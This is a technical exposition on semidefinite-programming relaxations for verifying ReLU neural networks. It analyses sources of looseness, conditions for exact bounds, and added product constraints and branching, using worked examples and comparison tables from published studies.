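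In the random tanh networks of Khalife and colleagues, generic constraints gave wider output intervals than fitted ones. Both programs used the same S-procedure, so the difference comes from the constraints. The gap usually increased with depth. For networks with 40 inputs and 16 neurons per layer, the generic intervals were 38.7% wider with two hidden layers and 93.3% wider with six. With 10 inputs and 64 neurons per layer, however, they were 87.7% wider at both depths.

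### Loss in the S-procedure

With a single quadratic constraint, the S-procedure normally loses nothing, as Yakubovich proved. One ReLU neuron with a limited input already has several constraints. For x between −1 and 1, the multipliers still prove the exact bound z ≤ 1. If x may lie anywhere between −7 and 1, the true maximum is still 1, but the smallest bound is 4/3. Its proof is the identity

4/3 − z = (1/12)(x + 7)(1 − x) + (1/3)z(x − z) + (1/12)(x − 2z + 3)².

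Two assignments with unequal weights show why no other multipliers do better:

| | x = 3, z = 3 | x = −3, z = 0 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4/9 | 5/9 | |
| Input constraint, (x + 7)(1 − x) | −20 | 16 | 0 |
| ReLU equality, z(x − z) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, z | 3 | 0 | 4/3 |

Both assignments are correct input-output pairs of a ReLU, so they satisfy the linear constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x. The only violation is that x = 3 lies outside the permitted range, and the second assignment offsets it in the average. Any weighted sum of the constraints must therefore allow an output of 4/3.

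The loss appears when the range extends much further below zero than above it. For x between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the bound is exact as long as |l| ≤ 3u. Beyond that point it is

(|l| + u)² / (8(|l| − u)).

With u = 1, this gives an upper bound of 1.33 for l = −7, 2.29 for l = −15 and 4.27 for l = −31, although the neuron's output never exceeds 1.

The triangle relaxation has no gap here, since its upper line ends at the point (u, u). For networks with one neuron per layer, relaxing each neuron separately can therefore give the better bound, as *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) notes. Since either relaxation can give the tighter bound, it makes sense to combine them. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues do this in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* and prove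 that the result is tighter than earlier semidefinite programs.

A single quadratic inequality also closes the gap in the example. The output lies between 0 and 1, so z(1 − z) ≥ 0, and

1 − z = z(1 − z) + (1 − z)².

The first assignment in the table has z(1 − z) = −6 and the second has 0, so their average violates the new constraint. This constraint follows from what we already know about the neuron. Multiplying z ≥ 0 by 1 − x ≥ 0 gives z(1 − x) ≥ 0, which is the same as z(1 − z) ≥ 0 because zx = z². But the S-procedure multiplies constraints only by constants, not by each other, so the program must include the product from the start.

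Brown and colleagues describe the same loss in terms of the matrix Z. One can write Z as a sum of contributions from several assignments, and a gap arises when a constraint holds for the sum but not for each assignment. Linear equalities are easy to enforce on each assignment. If the program requires a linear expression to average b and its square to average b², the expression has zero variance, so it equals b in every assignment. This does not work for inequalities, because a quantity can be non-negative on average but negative in some assignments. Brown and colleagues found that inequalities are the only possible source of a gap when one relaxes their exact reformulation of the problem to a semidefinite program.

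### Missing relations between neurons

In the running example, the semidefinite program gives a bound of 2.414 and the triangle relaxation gives 3, while the true maximum is 2.

The triangle relaxation is looser because it limits each neuron without regard to the other. Fix the input at (0.5, 0.5), where the true activations are 1 and 0. The triangles allow any z₁ between 1 and 1.5 together with any z₂ between 0 and 1, including the pair (1.5, 1). In the semidefinite program, an activation can exceed its true value only if the square of its pre-activation has a large average. The two pre-activations share a limit on these squares:

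y₁² + y₂² = 2(x₁² + x₂²) ≤ 4.

At this input, z₁ can therefore reach 1.5 only if z₂ is 0, and z₂ can reach its largest value, 0.866, only if z₁ is 1.

Chiu and colleagues measured how much such coupling can matter when the perturbation set is a ball. Suppose n inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 around zero and a ReLU is applied to each. Linear bound propagation uses max(0, x_i) ≤ x_i/2 + 1/2 for every neuron, so the sum of the activations is at most half the sum of the inputs, plus n/2. But max(0, x_i) − x_i/2 equals |x_i|/2, and the sum of all |x_i| on the ball is at most √n. The constant can therefore shrink from n/2 to √n/2, or from 50 to 5 with 100 neurons. Chiu and colleagues obtain the smaller constant from a semidefinite relaxation and prove that, for this kind of network, it improves on bound propagation by at most a factor of √n.

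Sharing inputs does not capture every relation between neurons. The bound of 2.414 came from the assignment x = (1, 1), z = (1.707, 0.707) and its mirror image, in which x₂ changes sign and the activations swap places. For real ReLUs the product of z₁ − y₁ and z₂ − y₂ is never negative, but in both assignments

(z₁ − y₁)(z₂ − y₂) = (1 − √2)/2 ≈ −0.207.

The repeated-activation constraint for the pair is slack in both assignments, so adding it cannot lower the bound. This agrees with experiments in which Fazlyab and colleagues dropped the pairs within a layer without loosening any bounds.

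The violated product does lower the bound. With its own multiplier, the bound becomes 4/√3, or about 2.309, and the proof is

2.309 − (z₁ + z₂) = 0.866(1 − x₁²) + 0.289(1 − x₂²)
+ 0.866[z₁(y₁ − z₁) + z₂(y₂ − z₂) + (z₁ − y₁)(z₂ − y₂)]
+ 0.217(z₁ + z₂ − 2.309)² + 1.155(x₂ − 0.75(z₁ − z₂))².

This removes about a quarter of the gap. The new term encodes a property that any two ReLUs already have, so it excludes only averages and no actual behaviour of the network.

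### Loose ranges for hidden neurons

For the single neuron with x between −7 and 1, the constraint z(1 − z) ≥ 0 restored the exact bound because the upper limit of 1 was exact. In a deep network, a verifier usually knows only some larger limit û, and the constraint becomes z(û − z) ≥ 0. For û between 1 and 3, the smallest provable bound is then

16û/(3 + û)².

A limit of 1.5 gives 1.19, and a limit of 2 gives 1.28. A limit of 3 gives 4/3, the same as no limit, so a correct range can still be too wide to help.

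Ranges also determine which neurons the verifier treats as stable. Add a second layer to the running example with the single neuron

z₃ = max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 2.5).

Since z₁ + z₂ never exceeds 2, this neuron is always inactive and its output is 0. Interval arithmetic only shows that z₁ + z₂ is at most 4, so it places the pre-activation y₃ between −2.5 and 1.5, and the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable. The program then allows the following average of three assignments, each with a weight of one third:

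| Input | z₁ + z₂ | y₃ | z₃ | z₃(y₃ − z₃) | z₃(1.5 − z₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 1.33 | −1.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

The inputs and first-layer activations come from real runs of the network. Only the values of z₃ are wrong, but on average they satisfy the ReLU constraints and the limits from interval arithmetic. The certified bound on z₃ is therefore at least 1/6.

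A separate semidefinite program for the first layer removes this gap. It proves that z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.414, so y₃ is at most −0.086 and the neuron is inactive. The verifier can then set z₃ to 0.

Khalife and colleagues call the loss of precision in interval arithmetic the wrapping effect. Interval arithmetic encloses each layer's activations in a box, which contains combinations of values that no input produces. The next layer starts from this box and adds more such combinations, so the ranges get looser with depth. For ReLU networks, Khalife and colleagues name loose ranges and treating neurons separately as the main sources of conservatism.

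They tested both on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, using the inputs of the "clear of conflict" property described earlier. The table gives the width of the interval for the first output, averaged over the networks.

| Constraints between neurons | Ranges | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| None | Interval arithmetic | 182.2 |
| Within blocks of up to ten neurons | Interval arithmetic | 128.2 |
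| Within blocks of up to ten neurons | Tightened layer by layer | 93.1 |

Linking the neurons made the interval 30% narrower, and tightening the ranges then made it another 27% narrower. The other four outputs showed almost the same ratios. The comparison does not include tightened ranges without links between neurons, so the size of each effect could depend on which step comes first. It also does not include the true widths, so the last interval may still be much too wide.

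Khalife and colleagues tightened the ranges by solving semidefinite programs that enclose each hidden layer's activations in a polytope, then using linear programs to find the ranges of the next layer's pre-activations. The average range was 39.3% narrower than with interval arithmetic in the fifth hidden layer and 61.9% narrower in the sixth. When they added directions that relate pairs of neurons, the reduction in the deepest layer reached about 96% to 98%.

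Loose ranges are also a problem for verifiers that don't solve semidefinite programs. Passing the tightened ranges to α-CROWN made its output intervals about 33% narrower. α-CROWN is such a verifier, so this test separates the effect of the ranges from that of the S-procedure.

### Accumulation with depth

The bound can worsen with every layer even when the constraints on each layer are exact. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) illustrates this with the network ReLU(ReLU(x)). The second ReLU receives a non-negative number and leaves it unchanged, so the network computes the same function as a single ReLU, but its relaxation is different.

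Take x between −3 and 1, and use only the input constraint and the ReLU constraints, without ranges for the hidden neurons. One ReLU gives the exact bound of 1. With two, the bound is 1.125. The program allows the first neuron to have an average of 0.75 while its square averages 2.25, four times the square of the average. By the formula for a single ReLU from the previous section, the second neuron can then average

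½(0.75 + √2.25) = 1.125.

The first neuron's output does not exceed 1 on average, but its spread carries over to the next layer, where it raises the average. Further ReLUs continue the process:

| ReLUs in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified bound | 1 | 1.125 | 1.305 | 1.457 | 1.556 | 1.767 |
| True maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the number of ReLUs increases, the bound rises toward 2 while the true value stays the same. A practical verifier would avoid this looseness here, because interval arithmetic shows that every ReLU after the first is always active. But in ordinary networks, each layer mixes positive and negative contributions from many neurons, so many later neurons remain unstable.

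Zhang tested how depth affects the relaxation, using networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The problem was to find the smallest change to an image that brings a layer's activations within a given distance of a target. For a convolutional network, the relaxation was exact in all instances when the problem involved only the first layer, and in none when it involved two or more. Zhang and *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* both prove that the relaxation is exact for a single hidden layer under certain conditions.

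The number of exact instances does not measure the size of the gap, since a relaxation that is off by 1% counts the same as one off by a factor of ten. The solver for the convolutional network was a local method that can miss an exact solution, although Zhang reports that it consistently found one when the relaxation was exact.

Fazlyab and colleagues compared the bounds from DeepSDP and the 2018 program on random networks of different depths. They drew the weights and biases from a normal distribution and let each input differ from 1 by at most 0.2. The table gives the average bounds over 100 networks at each depth. Mixed-integer programming finds the true maximum, but its running time rose from 0.04 seconds for one hidden layer to 26 seconds for two, and there are no exact values for deeper networks.

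| Hidden layers | True maximum | DeepSDP | 2018 program | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | not available | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | not available | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | not available | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 |

DeepSDP's average bound goes from about 5% above the average true maximum with one hidden layer to 24% above it with two. For the 2018 program, the gap grows from 6% to 34%.

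From the second layer on, DeepSDP's bound grows by a factor of about 4.4 with each layer, but not all of this growth is looseness, because the true maximum also changes with depth. The true maximum almost doubles between one layer and two. If it kept growing at that rate, it would be about 14 with five layers, and DeepSDP's bound would be more than 15 times too large. If it grew as fast as the bound after the second layer, it would be about 177, and the bound would still be only 24% too large. The table is compatible with both. Attacking the deeper networks would narrow the possibilities, because any output an attack finds is a lower bound on the true maximum.

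The linear program's bound grows faster with depth than DeepSDP's. It is 1.6 times as large with one hidden layer and almost 14 times as large with five. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) states that a semidefinite program removes a larger share of the linear program's gap as the number of layers increases. The share did not increase between the two depths with exact values, where DeepSDP removed about 93% of the gap with one hidden layer and 91% with two. It could still rise in deeper networks, but calculating it there requires the true maximum, not just the ratio of the two bounds.

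Tests in which the true maximum is known at every depth give better evidence that depth increases the gap. Zhang and colleagues generated 100 random networks for each depth, with two inputs and four neurons in each hidden layer, small enough for mixed-integer programming to find the true maximum. The bounds from the 2018 program moved further from the exact values as the networks got deeper. The gap also grew when they widened a network with a single hidden layer.

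Zhang and colleagues also solved the doubly non-negative relaxation, which additionally requires products of non-negative quantities to be non-negative. It was exact in all but two instances, so almost all of the 2018 program's gap in these tests came from missing product constraints, including those between neurons in different layers. They leave open whether this holds for larger, trained networks.

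## When the bound is exact

A certified bound is exact if the network reaches it at some permitted input. The optimal matrix Z of the moment form sometimes contains such an input, so a user can check for exactness after solving the program. Some theorems also guarantee exactness in advance, under conditions on the network and the perturbation set.

### Recovering a worst-case input

If the optimal Z has rank one, it comes from a single run of the network, and its first row lists the input x and the activations of that run. The output at x is d, so the gap is zero and x is a worst-case input.

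In the running example, Z has rank two when the inputs fill a square. Replacing the square with the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 leaves the true maximum at 2, which the network reaches at (1, 0), but lowers the certified bound to 2. The proof is

2 − (z₁ + z₂) = (1 − x₁² − x₂²) + z₁(y₁ − z₁) + z₂(y₂ − z₂)
+ ½[(1 − x₁)² + x₂² + (z₁ + z₂ − 1 − x₁)² + (z₁ − z₂ − x₂)²].

The four squares are all zero only at x = (1, 0), z = (1, 1). At the optimum, ⟨R, Z⟩ = 0, so Z must be the rank-one matrix for this run of the network.

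Checking the inputs is enough to test a computed Z. The variance of input j is Z[x_j x_j] − Z[x_j]², and zero variance means that the input's vector is parallel to **e**. Zhang proved that if all input vectors are parallel to **e**, the activation vectors are too. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation y has zero variance. The ReLU equality gives Z[zz] = yZ[z]. If y is negative, Z[zz] must be zero, so z has zero variance. Otherwise, Z[z] ≥ y, so Z[zz] is at most Z[z]² and z again has zero variance. The same argument applies to the next layer.

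Solvers return approximate matrices, so Zhang counted a matrix as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest. A large ratio doesn't prove that the bound is exact, but running the network on the input in the matrix's first row can. The network's output on that input is a lower bound on f*, so if the output is within 0.001 of a valid d, the gap is at most 0.001. This check also works when the solver is inaccurate, which was common for the deep networks that Ueda and colleagues tested.

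The bound can be exact even when the optimal matrix has rank above 1. Take the network max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which computes |x|, with x between −1 and 1. The certified bound is 1, which the network reaches at both x = 1 and x = −1. An interior-point solver converges to an optimal matrix of the highest possible rank, here the average of the matrices for these two inputs. Its first row contains x = 0, where the network outputs 0 instead of 1, so the test is inconclusive.

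For this reason, Zhang calls a relaxation tight only if its rank-one solution is unique. Brown and colleagues propose a less restrictive definition, under which an optimal Z of any rank is exact if it also satisfies the constraints of their exact reformulation. In their example, the network has several worst-case inputs, all at corners of the input box. They recover these inputs by factoring Z into vectors with non-negative entries. For |x|, this factorisation gives the two runs at 1 and −1.

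If the bound is not exact, the distance of Z from rank one can still be useful. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness* (2021) defines a "rank-1 gap" for networks with one hidden layer. The gap is never negative and is zero for every rank-one matrix. It motivates a way of splitting the input set that pushes the solution towards lower rank.

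### One hidden layer

Zhang's theorems concern a different problem from the maximisation of a margin. Zhang starts with the smallest change to an input x̂ that makes a network misclassify it. This is a minimisation, so the relaxation gives a lower bound on the size of the change. Zhang then replaces misclassification with the condition that the last hidden layer's activations h(x) lie within a distance ρ of a chosen target t:

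minimise ‖x − x̂‖ subject to ‖h(x) − t‖ ≤ ρ.

A very large ball looks like a half-space near its boundary, so the original problem is the limit as ρ goes to infinity. For finite ρ and a suitable target, the solution is a successful attack, but not necessarily the smallest one.

In the relaxation for a single neuron z = max(0, x), the vector **z** lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to **x**. **z** must also lie within ρ of t**e**, which confines **x** to a region bounded by a hyperbola whose axis points along **e**. The relaxation finds the point of this region nearest to x̂**e**, and it is exact if and only if that point lies on the axis.

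With t = 1 and x̂ = −3, for example, the relaxation is exact for ρ below 1/4, loose from 1/4 up to 1, and exact again from 1 onwards. At ρ = 1/2, a real neuron requires x = 0.5, which is 3.5 away from x̂. The relaxation's solution is instead a vector **x** of length 1.5 perpendicular to **e**, at a distance of √(9 + 2.25), or about 3.35, from −3**e**. This **x** has an average value of 0, for which a real ReLU would output 0, but the relaxed activation averages 0.6. From ρ = 1 onwards, an output of 0 is close enough to the target, so x̂ does not have to change.

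Zhang's theorem for a whole layer z = max(0, Wx) gives two sufficient conditions. The first is that x̂ already meets the target, which makes the smallest distance zero. The second requires both

ρ < t_min / (2(1 + κ)) and max_i |(Wx̂ − t)_i| < t_min² / (2ρκ),

where t_min is the smallest entry of t and κ = ‖W‖² ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖_∞. The proof gives each neuron a share of the permitted error, which confines the input vectors to an intersection of hyperbolic regions. It then uses the S-procedure to show that the nearest point lies on the axis. Several quadratic constraints are involved, so the S-procedure can lose precision, and the theorem is only a sufficient condition.

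The second condition covers only easy instances. Since ρ is smaller than every entry of t, every neuron must be active at any solution. The ReLUs then act as linear functions, and the original problem is already convex. The condition also requires WWᵀ to be invertible, so the layer cannot have more neurons than inputs.

Neither network on which Zhang tested this problem meets that requirement. One has 50 neurons in its first layer but only 49 inputs, because Zhang reduced the digit images to 7 × 7 pixels. The other is a convolutional network with 784 inputs and at least 2,704 neurons in its first layer. The theorem therefore does not explain why the relaxation was exact in every first-layer instance on the convolutional network. The relaxation seems to be exact more often than the theorem guarantees, at least for targets that come from real images. Zhang used the activations of one test image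 as the target for the next, with 1,000 instances for each setting. Each instance took 5 to 20 minutes to solve on the smaller network and 15 to 60 minutes on the convolutional one.

These results do not carry over to margins. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* states that the relaxation is not tight even for single-layer networks, and the running example on the square confirms this. Zhang also tested misclassification at increasing values of ρ on a network with one layer of 50 neurons. The relaxation was exact for ρ between 0.07 and 0.4 and for ρ above 60, but loose between 0.4 and 60. Even in the loose range, the input it returned fooled the network.

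### Why a second layer usually breaks exactness

With two hidden layers, the first layer's activations no longer have to lie in a ball around the target. They only have to produce second-layer activations in that ball, which confines them to a hyperbolic region instead. In Zhang's example of two ReLUs in a row, if the first activation **z** is at an angle θ to **e**, the nearest permitted input vector is at a distance of

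|**z**| − x̂ cos θ.

If x̂ is negative, tilting **z** away from **e** reduces the second term's contribution, but **z** must usually be longer to stay in the permitted region. In a small ball around the target, the extra length outweighs the benefit unless x̂ is far below zero. A hyperbola bends away more slowly, so a tilted **z** can be almost as short as one on the axis.

With t = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the relaxation of one ReLU is exact for every x̂ above −4. With two ReLUs, it is exact only for x̂ above about −0.67. At x̂ = −3, the true distance is 3.8 in both cases, but the relaxation with two ReLUs gives 2.79. For several layers, Zhang proves exactness only in the trivial case where x̂ already meets the target.

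### Conditions for DeepSDP

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, by Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), studies when DeepSDP's bound is exact. DeepSDP uses the multiplier form, but if the input set is bounded, so is the set of permitted matrices, and the two forms have the same value. A rank-one Z then shows that the bound is exact.

For a single neuron, the analysis splits the problem into two stages. The first finds the best activation vector for a given input vector, and the second finds the best input vector. If the second stage gives a vector parallel to **e**, the solution has rank one. This happens when the pre-activation is not negative at the centre of the input interval.

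The largest relaxed activation is ½(**y**·**e** + |**y**|), where the vector **y** lies in a ball centred on the axis. If the centre is at or above zero, the top of the ball maximises both terms. If it is below zero, the top no longer maximises |**y**|, so the bound may not be exact. For a pre-activation between l and u, the centre is at or above zero when |l| ≤ u. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the bound is exact up to |l| = 3u.

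The result extends to a layer whose input set is a box if the weight matrix is diagonal and every neuron meets the condition. Each neuron then has its own input, so the problem separates into one problem per neuron. The weight matrix of a trained layer is normally not diagonal, because each neuron combines many inputs. The paper includes no experiments.

According to a third theorem, DeepSDP is exact for one layer with an ellipsoid as its input set, without further assumptions. This cannot be correct as stated, because an interval is a one-dimensional ellipsoid and the earlier example of a single ReLU with inputs between −7 and 1 has a gap. The proof treats two quantities as fixed although they vary with another vector in the problem.

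The theorem fails even when the ellipsoid is centred at zero. One counterexample is the sum of three ReLUs on a disc of radius 1, with weight vectors of length 1 pointing 120° apart. The true maximum is 1, but the semidefinite bound is 3/(2√2), or about 1.06. The bound is exact for the running example on the disc, so an ellipsoid can help, but it does not guarantee exactness.

### Order-two certificates and shared inputs

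A more powerful type of certificate can be exact where DeepSDP is not. An order-two sum-of-squares relaxation lets the multipliers be polynomials instead of constants, as long as the degree of each product is at most four. The multipliers of inequalities must be sums of squares. For the ReLU with inputs between −7 and 1, this gives the exact bound:

1 − z = (1 − z)² + z(1 − z)² + z²(1 − x) + z · z(x − z).

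The first three terms are non-negative and the last is zero. The proof does not use the lower limit of −7, so it works for any lower limit.

The disadvantage is a larger matrix. With five variables, it has 21 rows at order two, compared with six in DeepSDP. A block-sparse relaxation keeps the matrices small by building a separate certificate for each group of neurons that share inputs.

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, give conditions under which this relaxation is exact for one hidden layer and a box. They draw a graph with one vertex for each unstable neuron and connect two neurons if they have an input in common. The graph must be a matching, which means that each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other. Each connected pair must also meet two conditions:

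- The shared inputs affect both neurons through a single weighted sum.
- Whatever the values of the shared inputs, each neuron's private inputs can still make it either active or inactive.

If the output also depends directly on the inputs, for example through neurons that are always active, then within each pair it must do so only through the weighted sums that enter the two neurons.

The proof fixes the shared sum at one end of its range. The two neurons then depend on separate inputs, so the convex hull of their possible values is the product of two triangles. Joining the products for the two ends gives the exact convex hull for the pair. Any linear bound on this hull is a non-negative combination of inequalities that each involve only one neuron. Order-two certificates for these inequalities add up to a certificate for the whole layer.

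Azuma and colleagues rely on their 2025 result for the single-neuron certificates but omit the condition on the centre of the input interval. DeepSDP is not exact for all such neurons, so this step needs the additional power of order two. Identities like the one above cover every neuron with one input. The proof also needs to cover neurons with two inputs, one shared and one private, but the paper gives no separate argument for them.

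Its only example has four inputs between −1 and 1 and the output z₁ + 2z₂ − z₃ + z₄, with pre-activations

y₁ = ½x₁ + x₂, y₂ = −½x₁ + x₃, y₃ = x₄, y₄ = x₂ + 2.

The fourth neuron is always active. The first two share the input x₁, and each also has its own input, x₂ for the first and x₃ for the second. The third shares no input with another unstable neuron. The true maximum is 6.5, at x = (−1, 1, 1, −1). A solver found an order-two certificate for the pair that shares x₁, with an error of about 10⁻⁸, which confirms the exact bound numerically. With constant multipliers and no constraints between neurons, the smallest bound is about 6.51.

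Fully connected layers almost never satisfy these conditions. Every neuron in such a layer uses every input, so any two unstable neurons have no private inputs and violate the second condition on pairs. The theorem therefore applies only if the layer has at most one unstable neuron. Even the more stable of the two single-layer digit networks from 2018 had about 100 unstable neurons on a typical image. Convolutional layers use fewer inputs per neuron, but they usually apply many filters to the same patch of the image, so each neuron still shares inputs with many others.

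## Additional constraints that tighten the bound

Any inequality that holds for every run of the network can be added to the semidefinite program with its own multiplier. The bound stays valid, and it cannot get worse, because the solver can always set the new multiplier to zero. But each added inequality makes the program larger, so the choice of inequalities matters.

The optimal matrix Z of the moment form provides a test. If Z already satisfies the new inequality, Z remains optimal and the bound does not change. Only an inequality that Z violates can lower the bound. In the running example, where the bound is 2.414 and the true maximum is 2, the test gives these results:

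| Added inequality | Value at the optimal Z | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated-activation constraint | 1 | 2.414 |
| Upper line of the triangle, (y₁ + 2)/2 − z₁ ≥ 0 | 0.293 | 2.414 |
| z₁(1 − x₂) ≥ 0 | 0.707 | 2.414 |
| (z₁ − y₁)(z₂ − y₂) ≥ 0 | −0.207 | 2.309 |
| (z₁ − y₁)(1 + x₂) ≥ 0 and (z₂ − y₂)(1 − x₂) ≥ 0 | −0.293 each | 2.162 |

The last row multiplies a limit on a neuron by a limit on an input. Its exact bound is √10 − 1, and the proof is

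2.162 − (z₁ + z₂) = 0.791(1 − x₁²) + 0.107(1 − x₂²)
+ 1.581[z₁(y₁ − z₁) + z₂(y₂ − z₂)]
+ (z₁ − y₁)(1 + x₂) + (z₂ − y₂)(1 − x₂)
+ 0.791(x₁ − z₁ − z₂ + 1.265)² + 0.791(z₁ − z₂ − 1.632x₂)².

These two products remove about 60% of the gap.

Fazlyab and colleagues found that repeated-activation constraints tightened the bound only for pairs of neurons in different layers. For ReLUs, replacing each of these constraints with its two product constraints can tighten the bound further but doubles the number of multipliers.

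### The upper line of the triangle

Batten and colleagues add the upper line of the triangle relaxation, z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), to the 2018 program, with one multiplier per neuron. For the single neuron with x between −7 and 1, this lowers the bound from 4/3 to the true maximum of 1:

1 − z = [(x + 7)/8 − z] + (1/64)(x + 7)(1 − x) + (1/64)(1 − x)².

The combined program, LayerSDP, is never looser than either relaxation alone. It can also be smaller. The line forces an inactive neuron's average output to zero, so the verifier can delete that neuron's row and column from Z without changing the bound.

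Brown and colleagues point out that the line, together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y, keeps only the average pre-activation between l and u. The individual assignments that make up the average can still lie outside that range, so a gap can remain.

### Products of linear inequalities

Optimisation researchers call the systematic use of product constraints the reformulation-linearisation technique. It multiplies two linear inequalities, then replaces each product of variables with the matching entry of Z.

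Requiring a square to be non-negative adds nothing, because a positive semidefinite Z already gives every square a non-negative average. Products of different neurons' values can tighten the bound, and one of them lowers it to 2.309 in the running example. Researchers have disagreed about which products are redundant. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* correctly proves that the square of z_i − y_i is redundant, but concludes that products of linear constraints only increase computation time, which the proof does not establish for products of different neurons' values.

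In 2022, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, showed that other products do tighten LayerSDP. They multiply the limits on one layer's values by the limits on the next layer's values. If z lies between 0 and u, and an activation z′ in the next layer lies between 0 and u′, this gives

z′z ≥ 0, z′(u − z) ≥ 0 and z(u′ − z′) ≥ 0.

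They also derive products within a layer, including the product of one neuron's activation and another's upper line. They omit the products that would tighten the bound in the running example. They discard every product (z_i − y_i)(z_j − y_j) on the grounds that Z ⪰ 0 already implies the constraint, but this is true only for i = j. They also do not multiply z_i − y_i by the limits on the previous layer. The optimal Z of the running example satisfies all the product constraints they keep, so the bound would stay at 2.414. A verifier could add the missing products to theirs.

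The number of products is the main obstacle. Two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons have 49,800 products of the kinds Lan and colleagues list. They use only the 30,000 that link the two layers, and add them in stages. For each neuron, they start with the products that involve the inputs with the largest weights, since those inputs affect it most. In tests on random networks with four to ten hidden layers of 15 neurons, the first 20% of the products gave most of the improvement in the bound. Later products improved it less and increased the running time more.

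They then tested the method on the first 100 images of the handwritten-digit dataset, using at most 20% of the products. They compared the results with Batten and colleagues' published percentages for LayerSDP, which lacks the products. Each method took the hidden neurons' ranges from either interval arithmetic or symbolic interval propagation, which tracks how neurons depend on the inputs. The table gives the percentage of images that each version certified. The attack column gives the percentage that an attack failed to break, which is an upper limit on what any verifier can certify.

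| Hidden layers | Survived attack | LayerSDP, interval | LayerSDP, symbolic | With products, interval | With products, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100 and 50 neurons | 94 | 80 | 91 | 88 | 94 |
| Five of 100 neurons | 91 | 60 | 75 | 82 | 90 |
| Eight of 100 neurons | 86 | 22 | 35 | 56 | 70 |

The comparison separates the effect of the products from that of the better ranges. On the network with eight hidden layers, the products added 34 or 35 percentage points and the better ranges added 13 or 14. On the smallest network, the better ranges mattered more. The two improvements hardly overlap in the deepest network, so both are worth making.

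In timing runs on five images, the products increased the solver time per image from 1,900 to 3,297 seconds on the network with five hidden layers and from 7,119 to 10,800 seconds on the one with eight. Lan and colleagues also certified 82% of images on a network with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, at 5,883 seconds per image. But interval arithmetic alone had already certified 80% on that network, whose training had favoured interval bounds. The result shows that the method can run on a network of this size, but it is weaker evidence that the method is needed there.

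### Non-convex cuts and branching

In a single run of the network, every variance is zero, whereas x₂ has variance 1 in the optimal Z of the running example. Requiring zero variance directly would close the gap, but the condition is not convex, because the average of two matrices with zero variance can have positive variance.

*A Sequential Framework* calls a condition of this kind a non-convex cut and approximates it with secants. Suppose t is a weighted sum of inputs and activations that lies between l and u. The parabola t² then lies on or below the straight line joining its two ends, so

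t² ≤ (l + u)t − lu.

This is the range constraint (t − l)(u − t) ≥ 0, applied to a weighted sum instead of a single neuron. It limits the variance of t to (u − l)²/4. Halving the interval reduces that limit to a quarter of its value in each half, and repeated splitting brings it towards zero. The method turns these splits into linear cuts, and adding more cuts shrinks the gap. But each round requires solving the full semidefinite program and a linear program, and Lan and colleagues judged in 2022 that this was unlikely to scale.

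The choice of t determines how many splits are necessary. *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023) finds one suitable t for each neuron. The left side of the ReLU equality z(z − y) = 0 is a quadratic form in the neuron's inputs and output, and its matrix has at most one negative eigenvalue. The method takes t from the eigenvector for that eigenvalue. For the first neuron of the running example, t is proportional to 1.366y₁ + z₁.

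If this t has zero variance for every neuron, the relaxation is exact. Let z̄ and ȳ be the averages of z and y. The average of z(z − y) is zero, and it equals z̄(z̄ − ȳ) plus the sum of the variances along the eigenvectors, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. With no variance along the eigenvector with the negative eigenvalue, that sum cannot be negative, so z̄(z̄ − ȳ) ≤ 0. But the linear constraints give z̄ ≥ 0 and z̄ ≥ ȳ, so z̄(z̄ − ȳ) must be zero. The averages then satisfy the ReLU equations exactly and form a real run of the network.

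The method adds the secant constraint for each t and solves the program. If the bound is too large to prove the property, the method picks the neuron whose t has the largest variance, weighted by the size of its negative eigenvalue, and splits the range of t at its midpoint. It then solves a semidefinite program for each half, and the larger of the two bounds is valid for the whole problem. In principle, repeated splitting converges to the true maximum. In the running example, the initial secants are slack, so only splitting can lower the bound.

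The next table compares the percentage of 100 images that each method certified. β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branching and ran on a graphics processor. Times are averages per image.

| Hidden layers | Survived attack | 2018 program | LayerSDP | Eigenvector cuts and branching | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100 and 50 neurons | 94 | 82 | 91 | 92 (2,161 s) | 88 (8 s) |
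| Five of 100 neurons | 91 | 52 | 75 | 80 (1,379 s) | 78 (238 s) |
| Eight of 100 neurons | 86 | 22 | 35 | 47 (625 s) | 69 (461 s) |
| Five of 200 neurons | 96 | 76 | 92 | 93 (3,875 s) | 84 (190 s) |

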